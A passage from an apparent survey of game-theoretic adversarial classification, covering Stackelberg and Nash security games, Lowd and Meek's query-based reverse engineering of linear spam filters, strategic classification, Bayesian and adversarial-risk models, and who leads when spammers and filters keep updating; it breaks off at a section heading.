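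Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, show that in many such cases the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker has seen its strategy. In their games, the defender randomly assigns guards to targets and the attacker picks one target. Guarding the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The paper proves that if the defender is always free to guard fewer targets than a patrol could cover, every optimal strategy for a leader is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. Pairing the defender's strategy from one equilibrium with the attacker's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. The defender can therefore commit to the leader's strategy, and it will still be a best response if the attacker has seen nothing and plays any equilibrium strategy.

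The proof compares the defender's optimal strategy as leader with one that minimises the attacker's best payoff, as every Nash strategy does in these games. If the leader strategy left the attacker more than that minimum, the defender could guard all the attacker's favourite targets more heavily while keeping them the favourites. The attacker would still choose among the same targets, which would now be better guarded, so the original strategy can't have been optimal.

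The email game with two filters has a similar property. The leader's mix is almost the same as the Nash mix. If the spammer can't see the leader's mix and plays the static equilibrium, the provider still gets −4, as it would with any other mix.

The result depends on the defender being free to guard fewer targets. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a single patrol must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker is interested only in targets 1 and 2, and the defender much prefers an attack on target 1 to one on target 2. If the attacker sees the defender's strategy, the defender covers the first pair only half the time, because more coverage would drive the attacker to target 2. Its payoff is 9.5. If the attacker can't see the strategy, the defender has no reason to limit its coverage, so it always covers the first pair. The attacker then chooses target 2, and the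 defender's payoff is −2.

Such cases made up less than 6% of randomly generated games with one attack, but they became much more common when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once. This makes the result less useful to an email provider, since a spammer sends many messages at the same time. A filter's weights also affect legitimate mail and all spam together, while a guard affects only the targets on the patrol. In the one-weight game, the leader's weight of 0.6 differs from the Nash weight of 0.75.

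For games like this, Korzhyk and colleagues suggest including the uncertainty in the model. The attacker sees the defender's strategy with probability $p$ and otherwise has to work it out. If $p = 1$ this is the leader–follower game, and if $p = 0$ it is the static game. In the one-weight game, a heavier weight provokes the spammer only if the spammer can see it, so the extra term in the provider's condition is multiplied by $p$:

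$$-z - p\,w\,z'(w) + w = 0, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w = \frac{3}{4 + p}.$$

The provider's weight falls smoothly from 0.75 to 0.6 as observation becomes more likely. At $p = 0.5$ it is 0.667.

The provider doesn't need a precise estimate of $p$. If it uses the Nash weight and the spammer sees that weight, the provider's cost is 0.019 higher than if it had led. If it uses the leader's weight and the spammer, seeing nothing, prepares for the Nash weight, its cost is 0.011 higher than with the Nash weight. If these two weights were the only options, and a spammer who saw nothing always prepared for the Nash weight, leading would be better whenever the chance of being observed was above 37.5%. Both mistakes are small compared with ignoring the spammer, which makes the provider's cost 0.133 higher than leading does.

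## When the players do not know each other's costs, or the classifier

In the equilibrium models so far, each player knows the other's costs, and in the leader–follower models the spammer also sees the filter. In practice, a spammer has to learn about a filter by testing it, and a provider can only guess what spammers earn. A modeller can drop either assumption or both.

### A spammer who has to test the filter

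Lowd and Meek measure how well a secret filter is protected by the number of test messages a spammer needs to get past it cheaply. Their adversary knows which features the classifier uses and can submit any instance to see its label. It starts with one blocked instance and one delivered one. It also has an ideal instance $x^a$, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and the cost of sending $x$ instead is

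$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|.$$

The adversary wants the lowest-cost instance that the classifier lets through. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers *ACRE learnable*, short for adversarial classifier reverse engineering, if some algorithm always finds such an instance within a polynomial number of queries. The number must be polynomial in the number of features and in the length of a description of the classifier and the two starting instances. The family is *ACRE k-learnable* if, under the same query limit, some algorithm always finds an undetected instance that costs at most $k$ times the minimum.

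The adversary only needs to find a low-cost message that gets past the classifier. This is a smaller task than learning the whole classifier, but it can still be infeasible. Suppose a filter delivers only two messages, and the spammer knows the higher-cost one. Each blocked attempt rules out only the message that was sent, so the spammer may have to try exponentially many to find the other.

#### Linear filters

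A linear filter blocks $x$ if $w \cdot x > T$, and it gives away much more. If the features are continuous, the adversary can proceed as follows:

1. Turn the blocked instance into the delivered one, one feature at a time. When the label changes, the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the instance is just on the delivered side of the threshold.
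3. Starting near the threshold, change each of the other features until the label changes. The smaller the change needed, the larger that feature's weight.
4. Go back to the ideal instance and change only the feature with the highest weight per unit of cost, until the instance gets through.

Suppose the ideal message scores 3 points above the threshold. One feature has a weight of 2 and costs 1 per unit to change, while another has a weight of 1 and costs 0.4 per unit. Changing the first by 1.5 units costs 1.5, and changing the second by 3 units costs 1.2. A mixture would cost something in between, so changing one feature is always enough. The knapsack problem of the 2004 game doesn't arise, because the adversary can change a feature by exactly the amount it needs. Lowd and Meek prove that linear classifiers with continuous features are $(1+\varepsilon)$-learnable, so the adversary can get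 as close to the minimum cost as it likes.

Yes-or-no features are harder, because even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete. If every change costs the same, though, linear classifiers are still 2-learnable. The adversary starts from a delivered message, undoes any unnecessary change, and replaces two changes with one wherever the message still gets through. It stops when neither step works. If another set of changes could succeed with fewer than half as many, its most useful change would do at least as much as the two least useful current changes combined, so the adversary would have found a replacement.

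In the earlier email example, three words lowered the log-odds by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and the spammer needed a reduction of 2.30. A spammer who knows none of these numbers can add all three words, then test the message with each word removed in turn. The filter blocks the message without the first or the second word but delivers it without the third. A fourth test shows that the third word can't replace the other two. With these four test messages, the spammer finds the same disguise that a fully informed spammer would calculate.

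#### How many tests a real filter takes

Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear filters that used about 290,000 yes-or-no features and were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, a method closely related to logistic regression. The simulated spammer could add or disguise words from a list, at a cost of 1 per word. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, and the table gives the medians.

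| Filter and word list | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

The worst disguise had a cost 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guaranteed factor of 2. These figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a first feature that mattered, which made up 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

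So keeping a linear filter secret forces the spammer to send many test messages but hardly worsens the final disguise. A provider that notices accounts receiving thousands of nearly identical messages could stop this attack. But Lowd and Meek designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they point out that a spammer who knows the field could use far fewer queries. They leave open whether what a spammer learns is still useful after the provider retrains the filter.

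### People who know only part of the rule

*Strategic classification* is a related problem in which people change their features to get a favourable decision, such as a loan or a university place. Unlike spammers, many of these people deserve the decision they want. The standard model assumes that they know the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes several ways to relax this assumption: people can assign probabilities to possible classifiers, infer the rule from past decisions, or know only a set of rules that includes the true one.

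In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the decision-maker publishes a set of possible classifiers and privately picks one. People plan for the worst case, so they change their features only if it is worth making a change that every classifier in the set would accept. For example, a firm might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. A candidate who is good at only one has to prepare for both, and may decide that this isn't worth the effort.

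Hikri and Rosenfeld tested this on synthetic data that no straight line could separate. With full disclosure, the best linear classifier they trained was 88.4% accurate. With two possible classifiers in the published set, accuracy rose to 94.5%, and with three, to 99.2%. The region that several linear classifiers all accept can have corners, so the designer can use people's reactions to draw a boundary that a single linear classifier could not. If people are uncertain only about the threshold, the boundary stays straight.

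More secrecy is not always better, however. If people know nothing about the classifier, nobody moves, and the designer loses the benefit of qualified people moving into the accepted region. In another synthetic test, qualified people's average cost of guaranteeing acceptance fell as the set grew, then rose again. These results assume that people want to be certain of acceptance. That is plausible for someone with one job interview, but a spammer who sends a million messages can settle for a good average success rate.

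*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* is less favourable to secrecy. In its model, people respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, with each classifier's weight shrinking by a factor $\gamma$ each round. Hiding the current classifier can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 if $\gamma = 0.9$. In other cases the factor is the largest number of different starting points from which people can reach the same altered features. One reason is that people who know they can't get accepted leave their features alone, but people who are guessing may change them anyway, which gives the decision-maker misleading data to learn from.

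The two results differ because of what uninformed people do. In Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, people who are unsure do not act, and the designer knows this when training the classifier. In the other model, they act on a guess, and the decision-maker is still learning the rule. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes the "price of opacity", which measures the effect as the difference in prediction error between a hidden rule and a public one.

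Other recent work varies what people are unsure about. In *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026), people know which fairness constraints the decision-maker might be using and revise, from round to round, their beliefs about the actual one. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adds uncertainty about which features cause which others. It finds that a person's best response is tractable if they are unsure about either the classifier or these causal relationships, but not both.

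### A provider that does not know which spammer it faces

A provider knows its own filter but may not know what an attack is worth to the attacker. Roussillon and Loiseau model this as a *Bayesian game*, in which a player can have private information, called a *type*. The adversary's type determines its payoffs, and the classifier knows only the probability $p_i$ of each type $i$.

A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* consists of a strategy $c^*$ for the classifier and a strategy $a_i^*$ for each type of adversary. The classifier's strategy has to be best on average over the types, and each type's strategy has to be best for that type:

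$$\sum_i p_i\,U_C^i(c^*, a_i^*) \ge \sum_i p_i\,U_C^i(c, a_i^*) \text{ for every } c, \qquad U_A^i(c^*, a_i^*) \ge U_A^i(c^*, a_i) \text{ for every } i \text{ and } a_i.$$

In the basic model, only the actual type is private. The model still assumes that both sides know the payoffs and probability of every type and how legitimate data are distributed.

#### One number for each type

An undetected attack $x$ earns type $i$ a gain of $g_i(x)$, and a detected one costs it $l_i(x)$. The classifier loses what the attacker gains, and also pays for false alarms. If it flags $x$ with probability $d(x)$, type $i$ earns $g_i(x) - d(x)\,(g_i(x) + l_i(x))$ on average. Suppose the classifier wants to hold each type to an average payoff of at most $G_i$. The lowest detection probability that achieves this is

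$$d_G(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \max_i \frac{g_i(x) - G_i}{g_i(x) + l_i(x)}\right\}.$$

Flagging $x$ more often would only add false alarms, so the classifier only has to choose a number $G_i$ for each type, balancing attackers' gains against the losses from false alarms. It then draws a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and flags every $x$ for which $d_G(x) \ge t$. When the payoffs are known, there is only one type, so the classifier chooses only one number.

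#### An example with two types

Suppose a provider receives 100 emails, of which 20 are spam. Of the 80 legitimate ones, 20 contain a link, 20 have an attachment and 40 have neither. "Link spammers" earn 10 from a delivered message with a link and 2 from any other. "Attachment spammers" earn 10 from a delivered message with an attachment and 2 from any other. Blocked spam earns nothing. The provider loses whatever the spammers earn, plus 3 for each legitimate email it blocks.

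The provider has to block 80% of messages with links to hold link spammers to 2 per message, since $10 \times 0.2 = 2$. It then loses $0.8 \times 20 \times 3 = 48$ to false alarms and saves 8 for each message from a link spammer, so this is worthwhile only if link spammers send more than 6 of the 20 spam messages. The same is true of attachments.

| Spam from link and attachment spammers | Links blocked | Attachments blocked | Link spammer's payoff per message | Attachment spammer's payoff per message | Provider's total loss |
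|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 80% | 0% | 2 | – | 88 |
| 16 and 4 | 80% | 0% | 2 | 10 | 120 |
| 10 and 10 | 80% | 80% | 2 | 2 | 136 |

In the second row, $G$ is 2 for link spammers and 10 for attachment spammers. The attachment spammers get everything through because they are rare. If the provider blocked all messages with attachments, it would save 40 and lose 60. The link spammers put links in only 6 of their 16 messages on average, because if they used more, the provider would do better to block every message with a link.

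Roussillon and Loiseau computed a larger example with 101 possible behaviours, numbered 0 to 100. Honest users mostly choose behaviours around 20. One type of attacker gains most from high numbers and the other from low ones. Here too, a type of attacker does better when it is rarer. The second type can use more rewarding behaviours when it makes up 5% of attackers than when it makes up half. The first type does better when the two are equally common than when it is alone, because the defender has less reason to look for it. The second type is better off overall, since some of its favourite behaviours are also common among honest users.

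Their test on card transactions shows how strongly the rule depends on the payoffs. It has a single type of fraudster, who gains the amount of the transaction, and the bank loses a fixed fraction of the amount when it blocks a valid transaction. The bank flags a €700 transaction about 90% of the time if that fraction is 0.6%, but only about 10% of the time if it is 7.4%. By the formula above, the higher fraction raises the fraudster's average gain per attempt from about €70 to about €630.

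### Simulating the spammer's decision

A Bayesian game still requires both sides to agree on the probabilities of the types. *Adversarial risk analysis* drops this requirement by advising only one player. The provider describes its own uncertainty about the spammer, works out what the spammer would probably do, and chooses the filter with the highest expected utility. It doesn't assume the spammer shares or knows these estimates.

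Naveiro and colleagues apply this to the 2004 game. When a message $x'$ arrives, their filter goes through these steps:

1. Take the shares of spam and legitimate mail, and the probability of each message in each class, from clean training data.
2. List the original messages $x$ that a spammer could have turned into $x'$.
3. For each original, draw a possible spammer at random. The draw fixes what delivery is worth to this spammer, what changes cost, how much risk it likes, and how likely it thinks the filter is to block each altered message.
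4. Work out that spammer's best attack, and repeat with new draws. The share of draws in which the spammer turns $x$ into $x'$ is the estimated probability $q(x \to x')$.
5. Calculate the probability of seeing $x'$ in altered spam,

$$P_A(x' \mid +) = \sum_x q(x \to x')\,P(x \mid +),$$

and choose the label with the higher expected utility.

The 2004 rule uses the same sum, but every $q$ is 0 or 1 because the provider is certain of what the spammer will do. Removing the uncertainty from the new method also makes every $q$ 0 or 1, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the 2004 filter. The 2004 spammer thinks it faces the unaware filter $C_0$, while Naveiro and colleagues centre the spammer's beliefs on the judgement of a filter that allows for attacks.

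The uncertainty matters most for spam that the spammer doesn't alter as predicted. In the earlier example, the spammer could add either or both of two words to an email, and all four versions were equally common in untampered spam. The filter blocks a version if the odds of spam are above 5.5. Suppose the spammer adds whichever of the two words are missing in 60% of the simulations and changes nothing in the other 40%.

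| Added words in the email | Odds under the 2004 rule | 2004 rule | Odds with 40% unchanged | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Deliver | 21.8 | Block |
| Only the first | 0 | Deliver | 4.9 | Deliver |
| Only the second | 0 | Deliver | 8.0 | Block |
| Both | 17.9 | Block | 12.5 | Block |

The level-3 spammer who defeated $C_1$ by sending the original email no longer gets through. The provider would block that email even if it thought there was only about a 10% chance that spammers send it unchanged. But the provider also blocks more legitimate mail, since it now stops three of the four versions instead of one. If it thought that half of spammers change nothing, it would block all four.

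#### Results on spam

Naveiro and colleagues compared their filter with naive Bayes on altered mail from three public collections, averaging the results over 100 random splits into training and test data. The spammer could add one word in the first row and up to two in the others. Each cell lists the result for their filter first, then the result for naive Bayes.

| Collection | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
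|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Spambase, one word | 91.9% / 76.1% | 1.9% / 6.8% | 17.7% / 50.0% |
| UCI Spambase, two words | 90.4% / 72.4% | 3.7% / 6.6% | 18.7% / 60.1% |
| Enron-Spam, two words | 82.4% / 53.4% | 13.2% / 28.3% | 30.5% / 100% |
| Ling-Spam, two words | 95.8% / 80.0% | 3.9% / 4.0% | 5.7% / 100% |

(In the first row, the paper prints 68% for the legitimate mail that naive Bayes blocked, but only 6.8% is consistent with its accuracy.)

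These tests favoured the new filter, because the simulated spammer's payoffs were at the centre of the filter's guesses. The filter assumed, for example, that each added word cost the spammer between 0.4 and 0.6, and the actual cost was 0.5. The comparison with naive Bayes also can't show how much allowing for uncertainty helps, since the 2004 filter would probably have beaten naive Bayes too. The test described earlier, with spammers whose beliefs differed from the filter's assumptions, is better evidence that it helps. But when the spammer behaved nearly as predicted, allowing for too much uncertainty made the filter less accurate.

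The method is also slow, because the filter has to simulate many decisions for every possible original of every message. Naveiro and colleagues save time by sampling the originals. Using half of them cut accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5% and typically halved the running time, but using a tenth cut accuracy to 84.1%. For classifiers that can be trained by gradient descent, *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) simulates attacks during training, so the finished classifier doesn't have to simulate them for each new message.

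### Whose guesses are stronger?

Adversarial risk analysis gives an answer that is only as good as the modeller's guesses about the adversary. Banks and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that a decision-maker who models the opponent's thinking wrongly will probably be disappointed. In the spam model, the hardest thing to guess is the probability the spammer assigns to the filter blocking a message. That probability depends on what the spammer thinks the provider expects, which depends on what the provider is thought to believe about the spammer, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where no more information is available and using a deliberately vague distribution there.

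Banks and colleagues reply that equilibrium models make stronger assumptions. A standard game needs both players' utilities and both players' probabilities for the outcomes, and assumes all four are common knowledge. A Bayesian game replaces known payoffs with types, but it assumes that the players assign the same probabilities to those types and know that they do. Someone defending against criminals has little reason to believe this. The modeller can also be unsure how the adversary reasons, for instance whether it looks for an equilibrium or thinks only one step ahead, and can assign probabilities to these possibilities as well.

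The reply is fair, but weakening the assumptions means making more of them. Banks and colleagues count seven quantities that a level-2 analysis needs, instead of four. A modeller who gives the extra quantities narrow distributions is as vulnerable to a wrong guess as one who assumes common knowledge.

In games like Roussillon and Loiseau's, equilibrium also provides the minimax guarantee if the payoffs and the shares of the types are right. Adversarial risk analysis doesn't provide this guarantee, because it optimises against predicted behaviour.

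### Choosing a model and testing its guesses

If the provider is mainly unsure what the spammer knows about the filter, it can start by running Lowd and Meek's attack on its own filter and comparing the number of test messages the attack needs with the number a spammer could send before the next update. If a spammer could easily send enough, the provider should use a leader–follower model, and otherwise a static one. The comparison should include a large safety margin, since a skilled spammer will need fewer tests than a general algorithm.

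A Bayesian game suits a provider that faces a few recognisable types of attacker, can estimate what each type gains, and loses roughly what the attacker gains. Adversarial risk analysis is better when the two sides' interests are not simply opposed, or when experts can describe the attacker's likely motives but nobody believes the attacker shares the experts' estimates. It also needs enough computing time to run the simulations, or a classifier that can do this computation during training.

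To check a Bayesian game, the provider can vary the shares of the types. Suppose the provider in the email example expects 16 messages from link spammers and 4 from attachment spammers, but each group sends 10. Its loss is 168 instead of the 136 it could have achieved. If it makes the opposite mistake, it loses 136 instead of 120. Ignoring a type that turns out to be common therefore adds twice as much loss here as guarding against one that turns out to be rare. The provider should also add a type that nobody has seen yet, because a spammer who could earn 10 from plain messages would get every one past all three filters in the table.

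The most useful check in adversarial risk analysis is to find how far a guess has to move before the decision changes. In the two-word example, the filter starts to block the email with only the second word when the share of spammers who change nothing reaches about 27%. For the email with only the first word, the figure is about 45%. A guess of 40% is too close to 45% for the provider to be very confident in its decision about that email.

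The provider should also test the filter on unaltered spam and on spam from simulated attackers whose payoffs and beliefs lie outside the distributions it used.

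## Who moves first when both sides keep updating

Providers keep replacing their filters and spammers keep rewriting their messages, so it is often unclear which side moved first. Dalvi and colleagues studied this briefly in 2004 by having their simulated spammer and filter play repeated rounds.

### The repeated rounds of 2004

The experiment used the Ling-Spam collection and a spammer who could add words at a cost of 1 each. Every round had the same steps:

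1. The spammer fits a naive Bayes model to the labels that the provider's filter gave in the previous round.
2. The spammer finds the cheapest worthwhile disguise against that model and applies it to the original, undisguised spam.
3. The provider classifies the altered mail with the adversary-aware rule, based on the same naive Bayes model.
4. The altered mail and its new labels become the training data for the next round's model.

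The spammer was therefore attacking an approximation of the filter. Dalvi and colleagues considered this fair because the approximation classified mail about as well as the filter itself.

The aware filter did significantly better than naive Bayes in every round, especially when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was 1,000, but its average utility kept alternating between two values.

The words that the spammer added caused this. Suppose a word occurs in 4% of spam and 16% of legitimate mail, so it lowers a message's log-odds of being spam by 1.39. The spammer adds it to many messages, and it now occurs in, say, 80% of spam. In the next model it raises the log-odds by $\ln(0.80/0.16) \approx 1.61$, so the spammer switches to other words. The word's share of spam falls back to 4%, it lowers the log-odds again in the following model, and the spammer goes back to using it.

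This cycle depends on the provider training the model only on mail from the latest round. If the provider instead pooled the mail from every round, the word's share of spam would be 42% after two rounds and would not fall below 16% until the seventh. The spammer could still return to the word, but much later.

In *fictitious play*, a learning rule with this kind of memory, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts it with best-response dynamics, in which each player responds to the opponent's latest move. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that under fictitious play the players' average behaviour converges to an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games. The earlier game with two filters is not zero-sum, but it has the same best responses as a zero-sum game, so the result applies. The provider's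 use of the broad filter approaches 70% of rounds, and the spammer's use of disguised spam approaches 40%.

However, the individual rounds never settle. A provider that trains this way should draw a filter at random from all the rounds, because the last filter is either narrow or broad and a spammer could exploit it.

### When alternating best responses settle

Some games settle without any memory. In the one-weight game, the spammer responds to a weight $w$ with the message $z = 1 - w/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the penalty for changing the message. The provider's best response is a weight equal to $z$. If the two sides take turns, each new weight is

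$$w' = 1 - \frac{w}{\kappa}.$$

The Nash weight is $w^* = \kappa/(\kappa+1)$, and subtracting it from both sides gives

$$w' - w^* = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,(w - w^*).$$

Each round therefore reverses the direction of the error and divides its size by $\kappa$.

| $\kappa$ | Successive weights | Nash weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 0.667, 0.778, 0.741, 0.753, … | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1, −1, 3, −5, 11, … | 0.333 |

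All three games have exactly one Nash equilibrium, but the players reach it only in the first. The more easily the spammer can change the message, the more each side overreacts. With $\kappa = 1$, the provider's cost goes through 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5 as the two sides take turns, so it averages 0, compared with −0.125 at the equilibrium.

The provider can stop the cycle by moving only halfway to its best response each time. With $\kappa = 1$ it reaches 0.5 in one step, and with $\kappa = 0.5$ the error halves every round. One of the methods Brückner and colleagues used to compute equilibria also takes partial steps.

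*Performative Prediction* gives a similar general condition: repeated retraining settles if the data depend weakly enough on the model. According to *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), *Performative Prediction* also showed that strategic classification is a special case of its problem.

With $\kappa = 3$, the weights settle at 0.75, whereas a leader would choose 0.6. Neither side accounts for how the other will react, so neither leads.

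### The slower side leads

Zrnic and colleagues studied what happens when one side updates much more often than the other. In each epoch of their model, the slower side makes one change, and the faster side then makes $\tau$ changes. If $\tau$ is large, the faster side has time to reach its best response, so the slower side is in effect the leader.

Suppose a provider retrains its filter every few hours, while spammers revise their templates once a week. The provider will soon retrain on messages from any new template, so a spammer has to plan for the filter that results rather than today's, which makes the spammer the first mover. If the provider instead keeps the same filter for months, the provider moves first.

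In the model, the provider can choose how fast it updates and the spammers can't. This suits large online platforms, which can monitor their data and retrain quickly. Zrnic and colleagues also mention ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to make the pricing algorithm raise fares, then logged back on. The algorithm reacted almost at once, so the drivers could plan around its reaction.

#### What the slower side has to learn

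If the provider is slower, it has to find the filter that does best once the spammers have adapted, without knowing how they will adapt. In the method that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, the provider deploys a filter with a small random change, waits for the spammers to adapt, measures its loss and uses the result to adjust the filter. The one-weight game with $\kappa = 3$ shows why this works. At the Nash weight of 0.75, the provider's loss is −0.281 once the spammer has responded. The loss is −0.267 at 0.80 and −0.292 at 0.70, so the provider learns to lower the weight towards 0.6.

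The proof requires that the provider's loss after the response is convex in the filter's parameters and doesn't change too abruptly. The spammers' average loss within an epoch must also approach the lowest possible loss against the current filter as $\tau$ grows. For a filter with $d$ parameters, the provider's total excess loss over $T$ epochs, compared with the best leader's filter, is then at most proportional to

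$$\sqrt{d}\;T^{3/4}.$$

The bound on the average excess per epoch shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so the provider needs 16 times as many epochs to halve it. The epochs don't have to be very long if the spammers improve their messages by gradient descent, start each epoch where they left off and have a loss with enough curvature.

If the provider updates faster, ordinary retraining is enough, as long as it reaches the provider's best response before the spammers move again. The spammers then have to learn how the provider reacts. If their average loss, after accounting for that reaction, approaches the lowest possible, and their choices vary continuously with past play, both sides' average losses approach those of the game in which the spammers lead.

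Both results assume that the slower side learns to anticipate the faster side's reaction. The game with two filters shows what happens if it doesn't. The table gives the average payoffs, with the provider's first, when the faster side reacts at once and both sides use fixed choices.

| | Slower side responds to what it last saw | Slower side anticipates the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider is slower** | −7, 3.5 | −4, 0 |
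| **Spammer is slower** | −2, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

In the top left cell, the two sides repeat the same cycle, and the provider loses 4 in one epoch and 10 in the next. It could avoid the larger loss by leaving the broad filter in place, but a provider that simply retrains on recent mail won't.

### Who wants to lead?

Zrnic and colleagues found two standard problems in which both sides do at least as well when the people being classified lead. One of them, linear regression, is easy to solve by hand. Suppose people want a high predicted score and can raise a feature by any amount $\mu$ up to a limit $B$, at no cost. The feature has a true weight of 1, there is no noise, and the designer chooses the model's weight $\theta$. People gain $\mu\theta$ from the change. The designer's best response to $\mu$ is $\theta = 1/(1+\mu^2)$, so people who lead gain

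$$\frac{\mu}{1+\mu^2},$$

which is highest at $\mu = 1$. If they raised the feature further, the designer would reduce its weight by too much. If the designer leads, the weight is already fixed, so people raise the feature as far as they can. With $B = 2$ the results are:

| | Change in feature | Model's weight | Designer's loss | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
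| People lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both sides do better when people move first, but the order makes no difference if $B$ is 1 or less. The example also depends on the model having no adjustable constant, because a designer who could add one would use it to subtract a change that everybody makes.

In the other problem, logistic regression, only people who don't deserve a positive label change their features, again up to a limit $B$. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when these people lead, whatever the original data. In some of their numerical examples, both do strictly better.

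They also simulated the learning process with 100 data points, 50,000 epochs and 200 fast updates per epoch. When $B$ was 2 and 10% or 50% of the population deserved a positive label, both sides did clearly better if the people led. The order made no difference to the long-run result when 90% deserved a positive label or when $B$ was 1. A second set of simulations replaced the limit on how much people could change their features with a penalty for changing them. Both sides again did better with the people leading when the penalty was low, but the gap disappeared when the penalty was high and 90% deserved a positive label. If an epoch lasts a week, 50,000 epochs take about 960 years, so the simulations show where learning leads but not that real players would get there in time.

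#### Why the one-weight game gives the opposite answer

In the one-weight game, both sides prefer the provider to lead. The logistic example differs because people's loss there, $-\mu\theta$, counts only the benefit of the change and leaves out the score of their original features, which the spammer's loss includes. The omission matters only when people lead, because they can't affect the weight when they follow.

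Making the same omission in the one-weight game reverses the result. The spammer's loss from the filter is normally the whole score, $wz$. Suppose it is instead $-w(1-z)$, which counts only how far the spammer has lowered the score. With $\kappa = 3$, the outcomes are:

| Spammer's loss counts | Leader | $w$ | $z$ | Provider's cost | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score | Provider | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.30 | 0.54 |
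| Whole score | Spammer | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.18 | 0.60 |
| Reduction only | Provider | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| Reduction only | Spammer | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

A spammer who leads and cares about the whole score changes the message a lot to make the feature less useful, which lowers its weight, while one who counts only the reduction in the score benefits from a high weight and so changes the message less. Delivery depends on the whole score, so an email provider shouldn't assume that it would gain by letting spammers lead. In the linear example, leaving out the rest of the score is harmless because the original features average zero.

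If spammers can also choose how often they update, the two sides may compete over who leads. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both want to lead, each will try to update more slowly than the other, and they might never interact. This conflict doesn't arise in the one-weight game with the whole score, because the provider prefers to lead and the spammer prefers to follow.

### Models in which the adversary leads

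Some earlier models of spam filtering already had the adversary move first, including one by Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla in 2009. In the game of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, the adversary chooses a transformation $T$ of the harmful inputs, and the classifier observes it and adjusts its rule to the best response, $h_T$. The adversary therefore picks the transformation with the highest profit after this adjustment:

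$$T^e = \arg\max_T\, u_A(T, h_T).$$

They chose this order because a company that already has a classifier usually keeps the same type and adjusts its parameters when the data change, since switching to another type is much more expensive. The company does make one earlier move, when it chooses the type of classifier and the features.

The model is meant to inform that earlier choice. A feature may separate the two classes well at first but become useless once the adversary adapts, so a company should compare features by their error rates at equilibrium. Kantarcioglu and Xi give an example with three features in *Adversarial Data Mining*. Half of the inputs are harmful, each feature is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and harmless inputs have a mean of 1. The adversary can multiply a harmful input's value by a constant and loses some profit for each unit of change. The initial error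 rates below follow from these distributions.

| Mean for harmful inputs | Profit lost per unit of change | Initial error rate | Equilibrium error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The third feature performs best before the adversary adapts and worst afterwards. The first is so hard for the adversary to change that adaptation hardly affects its error rate, but it never separated the classes very well. The company should therefore choose the second.

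A company may also be able to make changes more expensive, for example by verifying applicants' claims to own a home. In one simulation by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, the adversary earned at most 1 from each undetected input and lost $a$ for each unit of change. Raising $a$ from 0 to 0.2 removed nearly all of the adversary's profit, but the classifier's error rate began to fall sharply only from about that point. A company that stopped raising the penalty once attacks were barely profitable would therefore miss most of the improvement in accuracy.

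#### Does a leading adversary give away its plan?

Brückner and Scheffer object that an adversary who moves first reveals how the data will change before the classifier has to commit. The classifier then only has to solve an ordinary optimisation problem, which is hardly adversarial. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues accept that the problem is ordinary once the transformation is known, but they want to know which transformation the adversary will choose.

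Who moves first can also depend on how fast each side updates. Spammers don't announce their plans, but the provider can see a campaign once its messages start to arrive. If the campaign runs for a week and the provider retrains within hours, it can train on the early messages before most of the others are sent.

How fast the provider has to be depends on the payoffs. In the game with two filters, suppose a campaign starts against the narrow filter and the provider installs the right filter after a fraction $f$ of the campaign. Disguised spam earns the spammer 7 before the change and −3 after it, so its average payoff is

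$$7f - 3(1-f) = 10f - 3.$$

Disguising spam is worthwhile only if $f$ is above 0.3. If campaigns last a week and the provider reacts within about two days, plain spam is the better choice, as in a model where the spammer leads. If the provider takes longer, the spammer does best to write for the current filter, and Brückner and Scheffer's objection is right.

### Learning without planning ahead

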